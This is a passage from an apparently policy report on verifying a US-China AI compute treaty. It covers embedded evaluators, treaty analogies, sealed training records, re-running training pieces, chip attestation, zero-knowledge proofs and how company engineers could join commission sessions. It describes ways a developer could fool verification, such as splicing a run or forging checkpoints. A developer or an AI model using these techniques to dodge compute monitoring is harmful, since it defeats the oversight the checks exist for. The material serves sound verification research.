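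Evaluators that work for several developers, as METR does inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, also pose a risk to confidentiality. The sdcTools handbook gives the example of a financial adviser to several companies, who can subtract his clients' figures from a published total to find their competitor's. An evaluator with several clients could do the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR has separated its Anthropic team even from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

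China would probably not believe an American nonprofit invited in by an American company much more than it would believe the company itself. The evaluators would be more useful to the US government, which could discover that a developer was deceiving it before it passed false information on to China. Legislation would help because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas bank supervisors work for a public authority. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators part of a law on advanced AI. If Congress did that, it could decide who appoints the evaluators and require them to check compute and report to the national authority.

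In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the same blogger, thezvi, doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming the risk assessments Amodei also wants. That doubt is reasonable for a long argument about risk, because a company can cover every required heading and reveal very little. It applies less to a compute figure, which an evaluator can check against chips, dates and electricity use.

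### What missiles and refrigerants suggest

New START used several levels of detail at once. The public saw national totals, such as the 1,549 deployed warheads Russia declared in September 2022 under a limit of 1,550. The other government received much more, including a database that listed missiles, launchers and bombers by base and gave each missile and bomber its own identifier. Only during an inspection did a government disclose how many warheads each missile carried. When inspectors reached a base, their hosts gave them the number for every deployed missile there, and the inspectors picked one missile to check.

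A total one warhead below the limit was hard to trust without inspections, since a single miscounted missile could have put Russia over it. The two sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The State Department later reported that it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. An AI agreement could still copy the structure by publishing a national total, giving the commission coded runs or size bands, and opening the records of one run when challenged. But AI developers could lose customers if the other side read their data, a risk missile manufacturers did not face.

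Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, each government reports national totals for how much of each chemical was produced, imported and exported. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, and for the main refrigerants the treaty originally measured cuts against 1986 levels. If a party asks the treaty's secretariat to keep its figures confidential, the secretariat merges them with other countries' figures in its reports.

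National figures suit the Montreal Protocol because it limits what countries produce and consume, whichever company is responsible. But they were wrong in one important case, that of CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and foam. Governments had agreed to stop making it by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. A year later, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, where annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes.

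China had found and closed some illegal producers, and there is no public evidence that Beijing knew of the main source when it filed its national figures. It may well have certified those figures in good faith because factories or local officials had concealed the source. Emissions fell again within a few years of the discovery.

Atmospheric measurements exposed the false total because CFC-11 drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades. Training compute leaves no comparable trace. Chip sales and electricity use are the closest equivalents, and they could reveal a large error in a national total, but perhaps not one of 10 or 20%.

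### Matching the form to the agreement

The strongest argument for totals is that governments could start using them soon. Totals give a commission less to leak, and a developer would have trouble claiming compensation for a national figure that didn't reveal its own. Chinese officials, whose law restricts what companies may send abroad, would also find a total easier to approve. If the parties wanted only to cap or freeze national compute, totals would be the right form. They would be declared as ranges, with one boundary set at the cap, and would come with an occasional right to inspect the underlying figures.

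The case for declaring firm-level data rather than certified totals is stronger wherever one company could break the rule by itself. Firm-level data lets the other side prove a particular statement false, which makes lying riskier for the company and its government. For a limit on single runs, the best compromise is probably for states to declare size bands regularly and keep full run records at home, open to a small number of challenges a year. That would keep most companies' details from the other government most of the time. This compromise wouldn't suit two governments that expected each other to refuse every challenge. In that case, neither should accept a limit on single runs without regular firm-level data.

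A rule about safety tests requires facts about each model from the start, though a coded name may be enough until the model goes on sale. An incident channel requires the company's own record of the incident. Hiding the company's name from the government whose system its AI agent entered makes little sense, because that government will want to contact the company.

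## Can a developer's data be checked without being handed over?

Opening a training run's records after a challenge works only if the developer couldn't have altered them first and doesn't have to reveal its methods. Under managed access at a chemical plant, staff can cover the gauges while inspectors swab a valve. Researchers have proposed four ways to do something similar with computer files: sealing the records in advance, re-running random pieces of the training, using chips that report what they ran, and proving a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it.

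### Sealing the records

A developer can seal a file with a *hash function*, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, or to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer could therefore give the commission the fingerprint of its training log in July and show the log in October. Anyone could then recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the log had changed.

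The developer can have one file checked without showing the rest of the log. Suppose the log consists of 10,000 files. The developer hashes each file to get a fingerprint, joins the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains. (This structure is called a Merkle tree.) To have one file checked later, the developer shows that file and 14 fingerprints from the tree, which together are enough to recalculate the final fingerprint.

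The other state learns very little from a fingerprint, but a careless developer could still leak information. If a file contained only a utilisation figure, a Chinese official could hash every number from 1% to 100% and see which one matched, so the developer has to add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Sending fingerprints only on the days of a training run would reveal when the run started and stopped, which the developer could hide by sending one every day of the year.

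Hash functions already protect everyday internet traffic, and the developer has to trust little beyond the mathematics. Software for sealing training records is less advanced. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that hashes and signs a model and its training records, but the system handles only small tasks with tables and images. The more basic limit is that a developer can seal false records as easily as true ones, since sealing only commits the developer to an account before it knows what the other side will ask.

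### Re-running random pieces

An inspector can test whether the sealed records are true by re-running parts of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this method to treaties from earlier research on how a company could prove that it owned a model. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, and the data used between checkpoints. To check one part of the run, the inspector loads a checkpoint, repeats the training on the same data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

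The inspector doesn't need to see any of these files. In Shavit's procedure, the developer loads them into a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster checks the files against their fingerprints, repeats the chosen pieces and reports only "pass" or "fail".

The inspectors choose the pieces at random. If a share s of the pieces is false and they check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false piece is

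1 − (1 − s)^k

If 2% of the pieces are false and 150 are checked, the chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The same chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of the pieces would require about 300 checks, and for one that falsified 0.1%, about 3,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking scientific research, points out that the formula holds only if the choice of pieces stays hidden until the developer has sealed the run.

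A developer might need to falsify only one piece of its records to cheat. If it trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it could leave out the middle of the run, join the two ends and declare 9 × 10^25. The records would be true except at the join, and checking 150 of 10,000 declared pieces would have a 1.5% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend re-running a few pieces and also testing every piece in ways that take little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

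*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) deals with subtler forgeries, in which a developer invents or rearranges data so that a false record reproduces correctly. Its main defence is to make the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its data. The paper also proposes checking whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data it has just seen, since models briefly memorise recent data. These tests caught every attack published by then.

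Baker and colleagues describe another trick, in which the developer's training program copies the expected weights from a file disguised as data instead of calculating them. They propose further tests but concede that new attacks remain possible. Reinforcement learning makes forgery harder to rule out because the developer can't fix the order of the data in advance when the model generates it during the run.

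When inspectors rerun a piece of training, the result may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, explains that exact repetition is difficult on systems tuned for speed, so inspectors have to accept a margin of error. They will accuse honest developers if the margin is too narrow and can miss cheating if it is too wide.

Nguyen and colleagues tried their system on 2,700 training runs, including some that they tampered with or invented. The system combined re-running with statistical tests and wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. At 4.4%, a commission that checked 15 honest runs would have about an even chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. Invented runs that copied genuine statistics passed the statistical tests, and only re-running exposed them.

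These models had at most 500,000 parameters, less than a millionth of DeepSeek-R1's total. The full check also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model once, mostly because the verifier trained a second model for comparison. A commission could hardly do that for a run on 100,000 chips. It could probably skip the comparison, though, since re-running caught most of the cheating and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

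### One disputed run

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the United States declares four runs below the limit and none above it. Chinese satellites show that a site in Texas with 100,000 chips was busy for 90 days between July and September. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is enough for four runs of 7.5 × 10^25 or one run at three times the limit, and the Chinese delegation asks which it was.

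The developer saved a checkpoint every 13 minutes, dividing the 90 days into 10,000 pieces. Each day it sent a fingerprint of its records to the Commerce Department, which the US delegation passed to China. The developer also sealed a random seed before each run.

In October the two delegations draw 150 pieces. Each seals a random number, then both open their numbers, and the sum determines which pieces they draw, so neither side can control the selection.

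The developer's engineers take the files to a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of it. China would supply, guard and operate the chips, so that it could trust the result, and the Americans would supervise the work and control everything that left the room. The cluster answers four questions with yes or no:

- Do the files match the fingerprints?
- Do the 150 pieces reproduce within the agreed margin, and do the others pass the cheaper tests?
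- Did each run start from random weights made with its sealed seed?
- Did each run use less than 10^26 FLOP?

The starting weights matter most in this dispute. Shavit warned that a developer could present one long training run as several short ones, each beginning where the last one stopped. This is impossible if every run started from fresh random weights.

| Stage | What the Chinese delegation sees | What the US delegation sees | What the developer sees |
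|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One fingerprint a day | The same fingerprints | All its own records |
| Draw | The numbers of the 150 pieces | The same | The same |
| Re-running | Its own chips and test programs, but not the files | Whatever enters or leaves the room | Its own files, and any test programs that China agrees to show |
| Result | Four answers | The same | The same |

If all four answers were yes, China would have good reason to accept that there were four separate runs. Those runs would also account for nearly all the site's computing time, provided that 40% was close to the best utilisation the engineers could reach. A failed piece would be a reason to investigate, but a damaged file could also cause a failure, so the cluster should repeat the piece before anyone makes an accusation.

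The starting weights could also raise a false alarm, because honest developers often continue training an existing model. The treaty would have to let them link the new run to the old one's fingerprint and add the two totals.

The delegations would probably argue about whether to show the developer the test programs. China would want to keep some of them secret, since a developer that knew the tests could prepare records to pass them. Shavit notes that the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods either. The developer would want to read every line in case a program was written to extract other information. Limiting the output to four answers helps, because they can carry very little information whatever the programs do. But 20 freely chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish a million possibilities, so the treaty should specify the questions.

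All this would be expensive. Repeating 150 of 10,000 pieces takes 1.5% of the original computing time, or 3.2 million chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 5,000 H100s would need 27 days, and its chips would cost about $160 million at 2025 prices. Shorter pieces would take less time to repeat but require more checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes. At five terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 50 petabytes.

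Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the pieces after each stage of training and deleting the rest. A commission that did this would have to draw pieces for every run, disputed or not, and keep the total number of draws secret, because a developer that knew there would be 150 could cheat safely after the last one.

### Chips that report what they ran

Nobody would have to spend 27 days re-running the training if the chips in Texas could produce reliable records of what they ran. The method begins with *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved control software. That software records what the chip runs and signs a certificate with a secret key stored in the hardware. A certificate could confirm, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. A related feature, *confidential computing*, protects data during processing,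 so an approved program can test a model without revealing the weights to the person who wrote the test.

The other state would see the certificate or the test result. The developer would have to trust the chip and its software to release nothing else, and the other state would have to trust that the developer couldn't make them produce a false certificate or result.

Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some form of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues could only outline how to make certificates that a developer can't delete or avoid producing.

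Such hardware has a mixed security record at best. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Some products have improved. Recent iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than early ones. But a government trying to cheat would have far more money than a student and as much time with the chips as it wanted. If it extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign any certificate it liked.

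Shavit expected well-resourced cheats to defeat the chips' protections, so he combined the reports with physical inspections. At random moments, each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later check a sample of chips for tampering and collect the fingerprints. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, he calculated that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^26 FLOP within a month. An owner with ten million chips would need about 6,000 inspections a year.

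Another option is to leave the chips unchanged and attach separate devices that both sides have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Storing all the traffic would be impractical. Baker and colleagues estimate that the connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. The devices would therefore have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of security device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips.

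### Proofs that reveal only the answer

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Four American developers could seal their quarterly compute figures, and their government could then prove to China that the sealed figures added up to less than a national cap. Cryptographers can already prove a simple sum like this with little computation. The proof would stop officials from altering the total, but it wouldn't show that the developers' figures were true.

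Proving that a training run happened as declared is much harder because the proof has to cover every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and training a large language model takes far more calculation per step.

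Researchers have reduced the computation needed by limiting what they prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only training that makes small additions to an existing model. Each training step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the addition, and a laptop could check the proof in under 10 milliseconds. Even at the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take almost two days.

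Liang and colleagues' method covers only the finished model, not its training history. The developer seals the weights, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the sealed weights achieve. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, which is about a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek-R1. Checking each proof took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations in the model for a sequence of 512 tokens, so a long safety test would take much longer.

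This could suit a treaty that required safety tests, because it ties the score to particular weights and neither side has to trust the other's machines. It wouldn't help verify a limit on training compute. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from its embedded evaluators. The developer also sees the test questions. By then it can't change the sealed model, but it could train its next one to pass.

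### Hidden chips and untrusted factories

All four techniques check only what a developer has declared, so they can't replace outside evidence, such as records of chip sales and electricity use, that might reveal a hidden data centre.

Each side also has to trust how the equipment was made. An American company designs the H100, so China might suspect a hidden flaw that let its owner falsify reports, and Washington would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues suggest taking random samples apart layer by layer, comparing them with the declared design under a microscope, and testing the design for hidden flaws. The inspection destroys the samples, and the chip's designer may have to reveal its secrets to protect the AI developer's. If inspectors found a flaw that software couldn't fix, the owner might have to replace the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million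 H100s at $30,000 each.

A trusted cluster is easier to secure because it has far fewer chips, but a run is easiest to repeat accurately on the type of chip used the first time. The United States restricts sales of its advanced chips to China, so China might have to accept machines from the American side or ask the developer to convert its code to run on Chinese chips.

Many proposals already rely on these techniques. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running. But Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research makes substantial progress. In early 2025, they found that most of the problems they listed were getting little or no work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a more ambitious scheme, in which a large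 run could start only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off their chips if the treaty body can't establish what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart offer a milder fallback. They think physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often make up for technology that isn't ready. An early treaty would therefore probably bring more foreign inspectors onto a developer's premises than a later one.

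## On what terms could company experts attend sessions?

Foreign inspectors at a data centre would deal directly with the developer's engineers, but those engineers have no automatic place in the commission's sessions, where delegates may well need their help. Suppose China accepts that the Texas site carried out four separate training runs, then asks why its chips kept drawing full power for a week after the last one ended. The engineers might have been testing new cooling pumps, but the US commissioner would be unlikely to know that. He would have to find someone who did, or promise an answer at the next session, perhaps months later.

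Public statements about the US-China incident channel did not say who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026). Godek and Elmgren want industry representatives in the subgroups of their proposed dialogue. An engineer could take part in a commission's work in any of four roles.

| Role | Who instructs her | What she hears | May she speak to the other side? |
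|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser at home | Her employer, in answer to officials' questions | Only what officials tell her | No |
| Technical adviser on the delegation | The head of the delegation | The delegation's private meetings, and the sessions it lets her attend | Only when the head of the delegation asks her to |
| Witness for one item | The delegation sets the subject; her employer's records supply the facts | Her own item | Yes, on that subject |
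| Company observer | Her employer | Whatever both governments agree to open | Normally not |

### How the United States uses company experts now

American policy has long preferred to consult company advisers at home rather than send them abroad. In 1975 the State Department, which thought its delegations had grown too large, decided that nearly all participation by companies would take place in the United States before a delegation left. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976) adopted the same rules. Each delegate must be indispensable to the meeting and represents the United States, not an employer. Helping to write the delegation's instructions doesn't entitle anyone to join it. The rules cover meetings of three or more parties, so they wouldn't strictly apply to a two-party commission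 with China, but they would be an obvious starting point.

Officials can get this advice fairly informally. In early 2026 the State Department offered space companies roundtables and individual meetings, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *USG Seeks Participation in Engagements with Commercial Space Stakeholders* (2026). For an AI commission, the adviser could be on call during a session. Geneva is normally nine hours ahead of California, so a question raised in Geneva at 5 p.m. would reach an adviser in California at 8 a.m., and the delegation could have her answer by the next morning.

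Company experts hear much more if they join a delegation as advisers. The State Department looked for such experts to join its delegation to a UN meeting on space law in April 2026. The Office of Space Commerce's *USG Seeks Private Sector Advisors for the U.S. Delegation* says that these unpaid advisers might attend the delegation's own meetings, give their views and go to relevant sessions. Anyone who had been a registered lobbyist in the past year could not apply, but an engineer at a company that employs lobbyists could.

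State Department guidelines from 1979 still govern private-sector advisers on U.S. delegations. They require the department to publish a list of delegations with private members, as it did for 1995 in *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (U.S. Department of State, 1996). That rule is sensible for a conference on telephone standards, but in a confidential compliance dispute, a Google engineer's name on the list would suggest whose training run was under discussion. An AI agreement would therefore need an exception or a long delay before publication.

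The space meeting is also a rough model for a witness. There, one outside expert could give a technical presentation of up to ten minutes, which the delegation would review beforehand. An engineer appearing as a witness before a compliance commission would also take questions. The other side could submit them in writing, and she would answer only those and then leave. Officials should check her statement for secrets, but if they could also remove awkward facts, the other side would have little reason to listen to her.

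An observer is harder to justify because she would learn what the delegates said without helping them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich democracies, recognises a collective business body instead of seating individual companies. USCIB, the business body's American member, says the body gives input across the OECD's committees. A similar group could observe a session on how to count repeated calculations, but it shouldn't hear a dispute about one member's cluster, since the other members are that company's competitors.

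Engineers can also meet their Chinese counterparts outside the commission, in unofficial "Track Two" talks organised by universities and think tanks. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the former White House official Sarah Beran recalls using such talks to float ideas for restoring military contacts after China cut them in 2022. Officials then negotiated the details formally. Such talks suit general ideas, but participants have no right to see declared data. Chinese companies may also be unwilling to take part. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that some refused to meet a visiting American delegation that July.

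### Who may speak for the United States?

Telecommunications companies regularly supply experts for talks on radio frequencies. According to RCR Wireless, members of American delegations tend to know the technical details of spectrum policy and have to support American positions, whatever their employers think.

Congress has also allowed some company experts to represent the United States at telecommunications meetings. A 1982 law, printed as a note in the U.S. Code's *Practice in United States Court of Federal Claims*, lifts four conflict-of-interest rules for an expert whom the government designates to represent it on a particular matter. The Secretary of State must certify that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified on that matter and that the choice serves the national interest. The expert must also file a financial disclosure report.

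An AI statute could copy the certification but shouldn't copy the full waiver. At a radio conference, a satellite company and the US government often both want more frequencies for American satellites. In a compliance commission, the interests of an AI developer and the government may conflict. If the developer had under-reported a run, the government might want to admit the mistake quickly while the company's lawyers wanted to admit nothing. An engineer should therefore never speak for the United States about her own employer's conduct.

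Politics can also affect who attends. RCR Wireless reported a dispute under President George W. Bush over a policy that could remove experts from telecommunications delegations because of their campaign donations. An administration quarreling with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in February 2026, might likewise exclude the only engineers who understood a disputed run. A treaty or statute could address this by giving the company a right to submit a written answer, even if officials chose someone else to present it.

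### Government employee or company representative?

American law puts most outside advisers into one of two categories. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017), agencies appoint *special government employees* for their expert judgment and *representatives* to learn what an interested group thinks. Special government employees typically serve part-time, for up to 130 days a year. The Ethics Law and Program Office's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2025) says they must use their own best judgment on the government's behalf, while representatives present the views of an industry or other group.

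The choice matters because it is a crime for a government employee, including a special government employee, to take part in a government matter that affects her own finances or her employer's. An AI engineer who joined the delegation as a special government employee could hardly discuss her company's training run without a waiver, because a finding against the company might stop the run and she might own shares worth millions of dollars. The rule doesn't apply to representatives, but they can't speak for the government.

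Officials have blurred this distinction before. In *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978), GAO, Congress's auditor, found that private advisers in commodity negotiations did not fully meet the criteria for representatives. It couldn't tell whether industry advisers in the coffee talks were special government employees. It also found that almost all private advisers came from industry, and it recommended more consumer representation. For AI, the equivalent of a consumer representative might be a safety researcher with no stake in any developer.

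The 15 trade advisory committees, including one for the digital economy, have a clearer system. Each has up to 50 members, who represent a company or organisation, work unpaid and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *ITAC 11 Charter*, for the steel committee, requires a federal official to approve every agenda and stay for the whole meeting, and allows that official to end the meeting at any time. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* (2026), members who mention their role when speaking publicly for themselves must say the views are their own.

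Groups like these come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which the government applies through GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001). The Act generally covers groups with outside members that officials set up or use to get collective advice. It requires a charter, a balanced membership, public notice of meetings and, unless an exemption applies, public access to meetings and records. Officials could ask one developer for facts without triggering the Act, but it would probably apply if they asked six developers for a joint recommendation on counting FLOP.

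The Act lets the government close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but the government would normally still have to announce the meeting. Congress exempted trade committees from this requirement where disclosure would seriously compromise American negotiating positions, and an AI statute could include the same exemption. Officials could also meet with each developer separately, which would reduce antitrust risk too.

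### Getting a security clearance

An engineer who only answers questions about her own company's run may not need a clearance, provided that the delegation keeps its secret papers away from her. An adviser who joins the delegation's private meetings probably would, because officials might discuss what US intelligence knows about Chinese data centres. The process has five parts:

1. **The person's clearance.** She can't apply by herself. An agency or a company with classified work has to sponsor her. She lists her jobs, finances, travel and foreign contacts on a long form, investigators check it, and officials decide whether to trust her with Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. This can take many months.
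2. **Need to know.** A clearance doesn't open every file at its level. Whoever holds a document must also decide that she needs it for her official task. An engineer who is there to explain cooling pumps has no need to know where American satellites are looking.
3. **The non-disclosure agreement.** Before she sees anything classified, she signs a standard agreement to protect it. The duty has no end date and continues after she leaves her job.
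4. **The company's facility clearance.** If she does the work as a company employee, her employer normally needs its own clearance. It must have a government reason to hold one, appoint a security officer and get clearances for its top managers. It also has to show that it can protect classified papers if it wants to keep any. An agency can avoid some of this by taking her on as its own consultant and keeping every secret document in government offices.
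5. **The review of foreign ownership.** The company reports foreign shareholders with 5% or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and important foreign customers. If officials think a foreign owner could influence the company, they can demand safeguards. These range from a board resolution that keeps the investor away from secrets to a trust in which cleared Americans vote the foreign shares.

Trade advisers usually face a lighter check than a full clearance. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026) requires US citizenship, a non-disclosure agreement and a "moderate risk public trust" finding, which is a background check for sensitive but unclassified work. The steel committee budgeted $370.50 for each background check. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Trade Advisory Committee on Agricultural Products Established*,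 one farm trade committee required a full clearance because its members had access to classified documents. An AI commission could use the lighter check for witnesses and require a full clearance for advisers who sit with the delegation.

### Developers with foreign staff and investors

These rules would exclude many of the people who know the most. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access for a particular job, but never to Top Secret information. AI developers recruit worldwide, so the engineer who managed the Texas cluster could easily be Indian, French or Chinese. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai could qualify, but investigators would ask whether Beijing could use them to pressure her.

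An engineer might reasonably prefer not to apply for a security clearance. A refusal could damage her career, and her employer would learn of it. A company shouldn't have to pressure staff to apply. It could get two or three willing engineers cleared in advance and have colleagues without clearances brief them, since the company's own records don't become classified merely because officials have copies.

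Foreign investors are a more manageable problem. Under the trade committee rules, a company is ineligible if foreigners control more than half its shares. Once foreign ownership reaches 10%, the applicant has to show that the foreign interest doesn't amount to control and wouldn't affect her advice. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reported a stake of about 11% in OpenAI at the end of 2025. An OpenAI employee would therefore have to show this, and OpenAI would have to report the stake in a facility clearance review, but neither rule would automatically exclude the company.

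Checking a company's shareholders reveals little about the risks a particular executive brings. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over what The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* called a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. He had attended the Trump-Xi summits in May and September. Nvidia had earlier said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Although the case doesn't show that a leak occurred, security-clearance investigators ask about close foreign contacts, and a commission would be unwise to exempt senior executives from those questions.

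A clearance lets a company expert receive classified American information, but it doesn't authorize her to disclose anything to the Chinese delegation. Only an official with the proper authority can decide to release classified information to another government. Even an engineer's unclassified explanation of her employer's chips must comply with export controls and the company's instructions.

A cleared expert can reveal a secret just by asking a question. Suppose a briefing told her that China had left a cluster in Inner Mongolia out of its declaration. If she then asked a delegate about power lines in that region, he might guess what American satellites had seen. An uncleared witness couldn't make this mistake because she wouldn't know about the cluster.

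### Duties after the session

A company expert may learn something about the other side's training runs that her employer would also like to know. The United States can classify information that a foreign government provides in confidence. If it did, a cleared adviser's non-disclosure agreement would cover that information for life. An uncleared witness would need to make a separate promise of secrecy, and it would be simplest for her to attend only for her own agenda item.

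Courts can enforce secrecy agreements. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 without submitting it for the review his agreement required. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim in the case that it contained classified information. Deliberately disclosing defence secrets can also bring up to ten years in prison.

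The Trade Secrets Act's penalties apply to special government employees, but generally not to company representatives, such as a Google representative who heard about a Chinese company's methods. The government would have to rely on her confidentiality agreement, the general law against stealing trade secrets, or a new statute. It probably could not enforce any of these against a Chinese expert who misused American data.

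A company can set up an internal barrier to keep what its expert learns in sessions from reaching its product teams. The expert would store commission papers on a separate system, stay out of decisions about future models and record any conversation with product staff about the talks. Banks use similar barriers to separate staff who know about a coming takeover from their traders. These barriers work less well for engineers, who may use a training method years later without remembering where they heard it.

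A barrier between a company expert and the product teams also makes her less useful to the commission. After a year away from those teams, she might know little about the company's newest cluster. Short terms would help, but each replacement would add another person who knows the other side's data.

Job restrictions have a similar drawback. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Seeking Employment and Post Government Restrictions* (2024), officials who are looking for work with a company can't handle matters that affect it. This would stop a technical adviser on the government's payroll from assessing Anthropic's records while she negotiated a job there. After she left the government, California law would make a longer ban hard to enforce. Congress could override state law, or the government could pay her to wait six months. Any restriction should depend on what the expert heard. A witness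 who discussed only her own employer's run has learnt nothing new, so there is no reason to limit her next job.

### When the company has a duty to speak

Secrecy about the commission can conflict with a listed company's duties to investors. American companies don't have to disclose all important information immediately, but they must file certain reports, and their statements must not mislead. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over half-truths but not over silence alone.

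A developer might tell investors to expect a new model in the spring while the government is ordering it to stop the training run because of a complaint in the commission. Unless the company says more, its forecast may be misleading. A company about to list its shares has even less freedom, since investors can sue if its registration documents leave out important facts that the rules require.

The national security exception in Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules keeps information out of filings only if the government has formally classified it. It doesn't cover information just because a company finds it embarrassing or a diplomat would prefer to keep it quiet. The order to stop the run might be unclassified even if the Chinese complaint was secret.

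Listed companies normally have four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay the report by 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by another 30, and by 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires further action by the SEC. An AI statute could allow a similar delay for commission business, with an official deciding each case in writing. It should also bar the company and its experts from trading shares during the delay, because they would know something that other investors did not.

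Employees may have a right to speak even when their company doesn't want them to. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer can't use a contract to prevent these reports.

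A hidden training run wouldn't necessarily qualify, because it could break a treaty without creating such a danger, and the engineer who knew about it might not have a safety job. But California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of state or federal law. If Congress made false declarations illegal, that law would protect an engineer who told officials about one. Federal law also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

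Reporting wrongdoing is harder when it involves classified information, because state officials often have no clearance to receive it. The treaty statute should name a federal inspector general who does, and every secrecy agreement should explain how to contact that office. The U.S. Department of State (2026) already mentions whistleblower protection in its rules on employees' public statements, and it counts lectures and conference talks as public appearances. An AI researcher on the department's staff might have to clear a talk but would keep the right to report wrongdoing.

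None of these laws protects an engineer who reports to the Chinese delegation. If she discovered that American officials had falsified the national total, she could tell an inspector general or Congress, but not the Chinese government. Some disarmament campaigners have argued since the Cold War that treaties should protect people who report violations directly to an international body, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that.

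### Can officials do without the companies' engineers?

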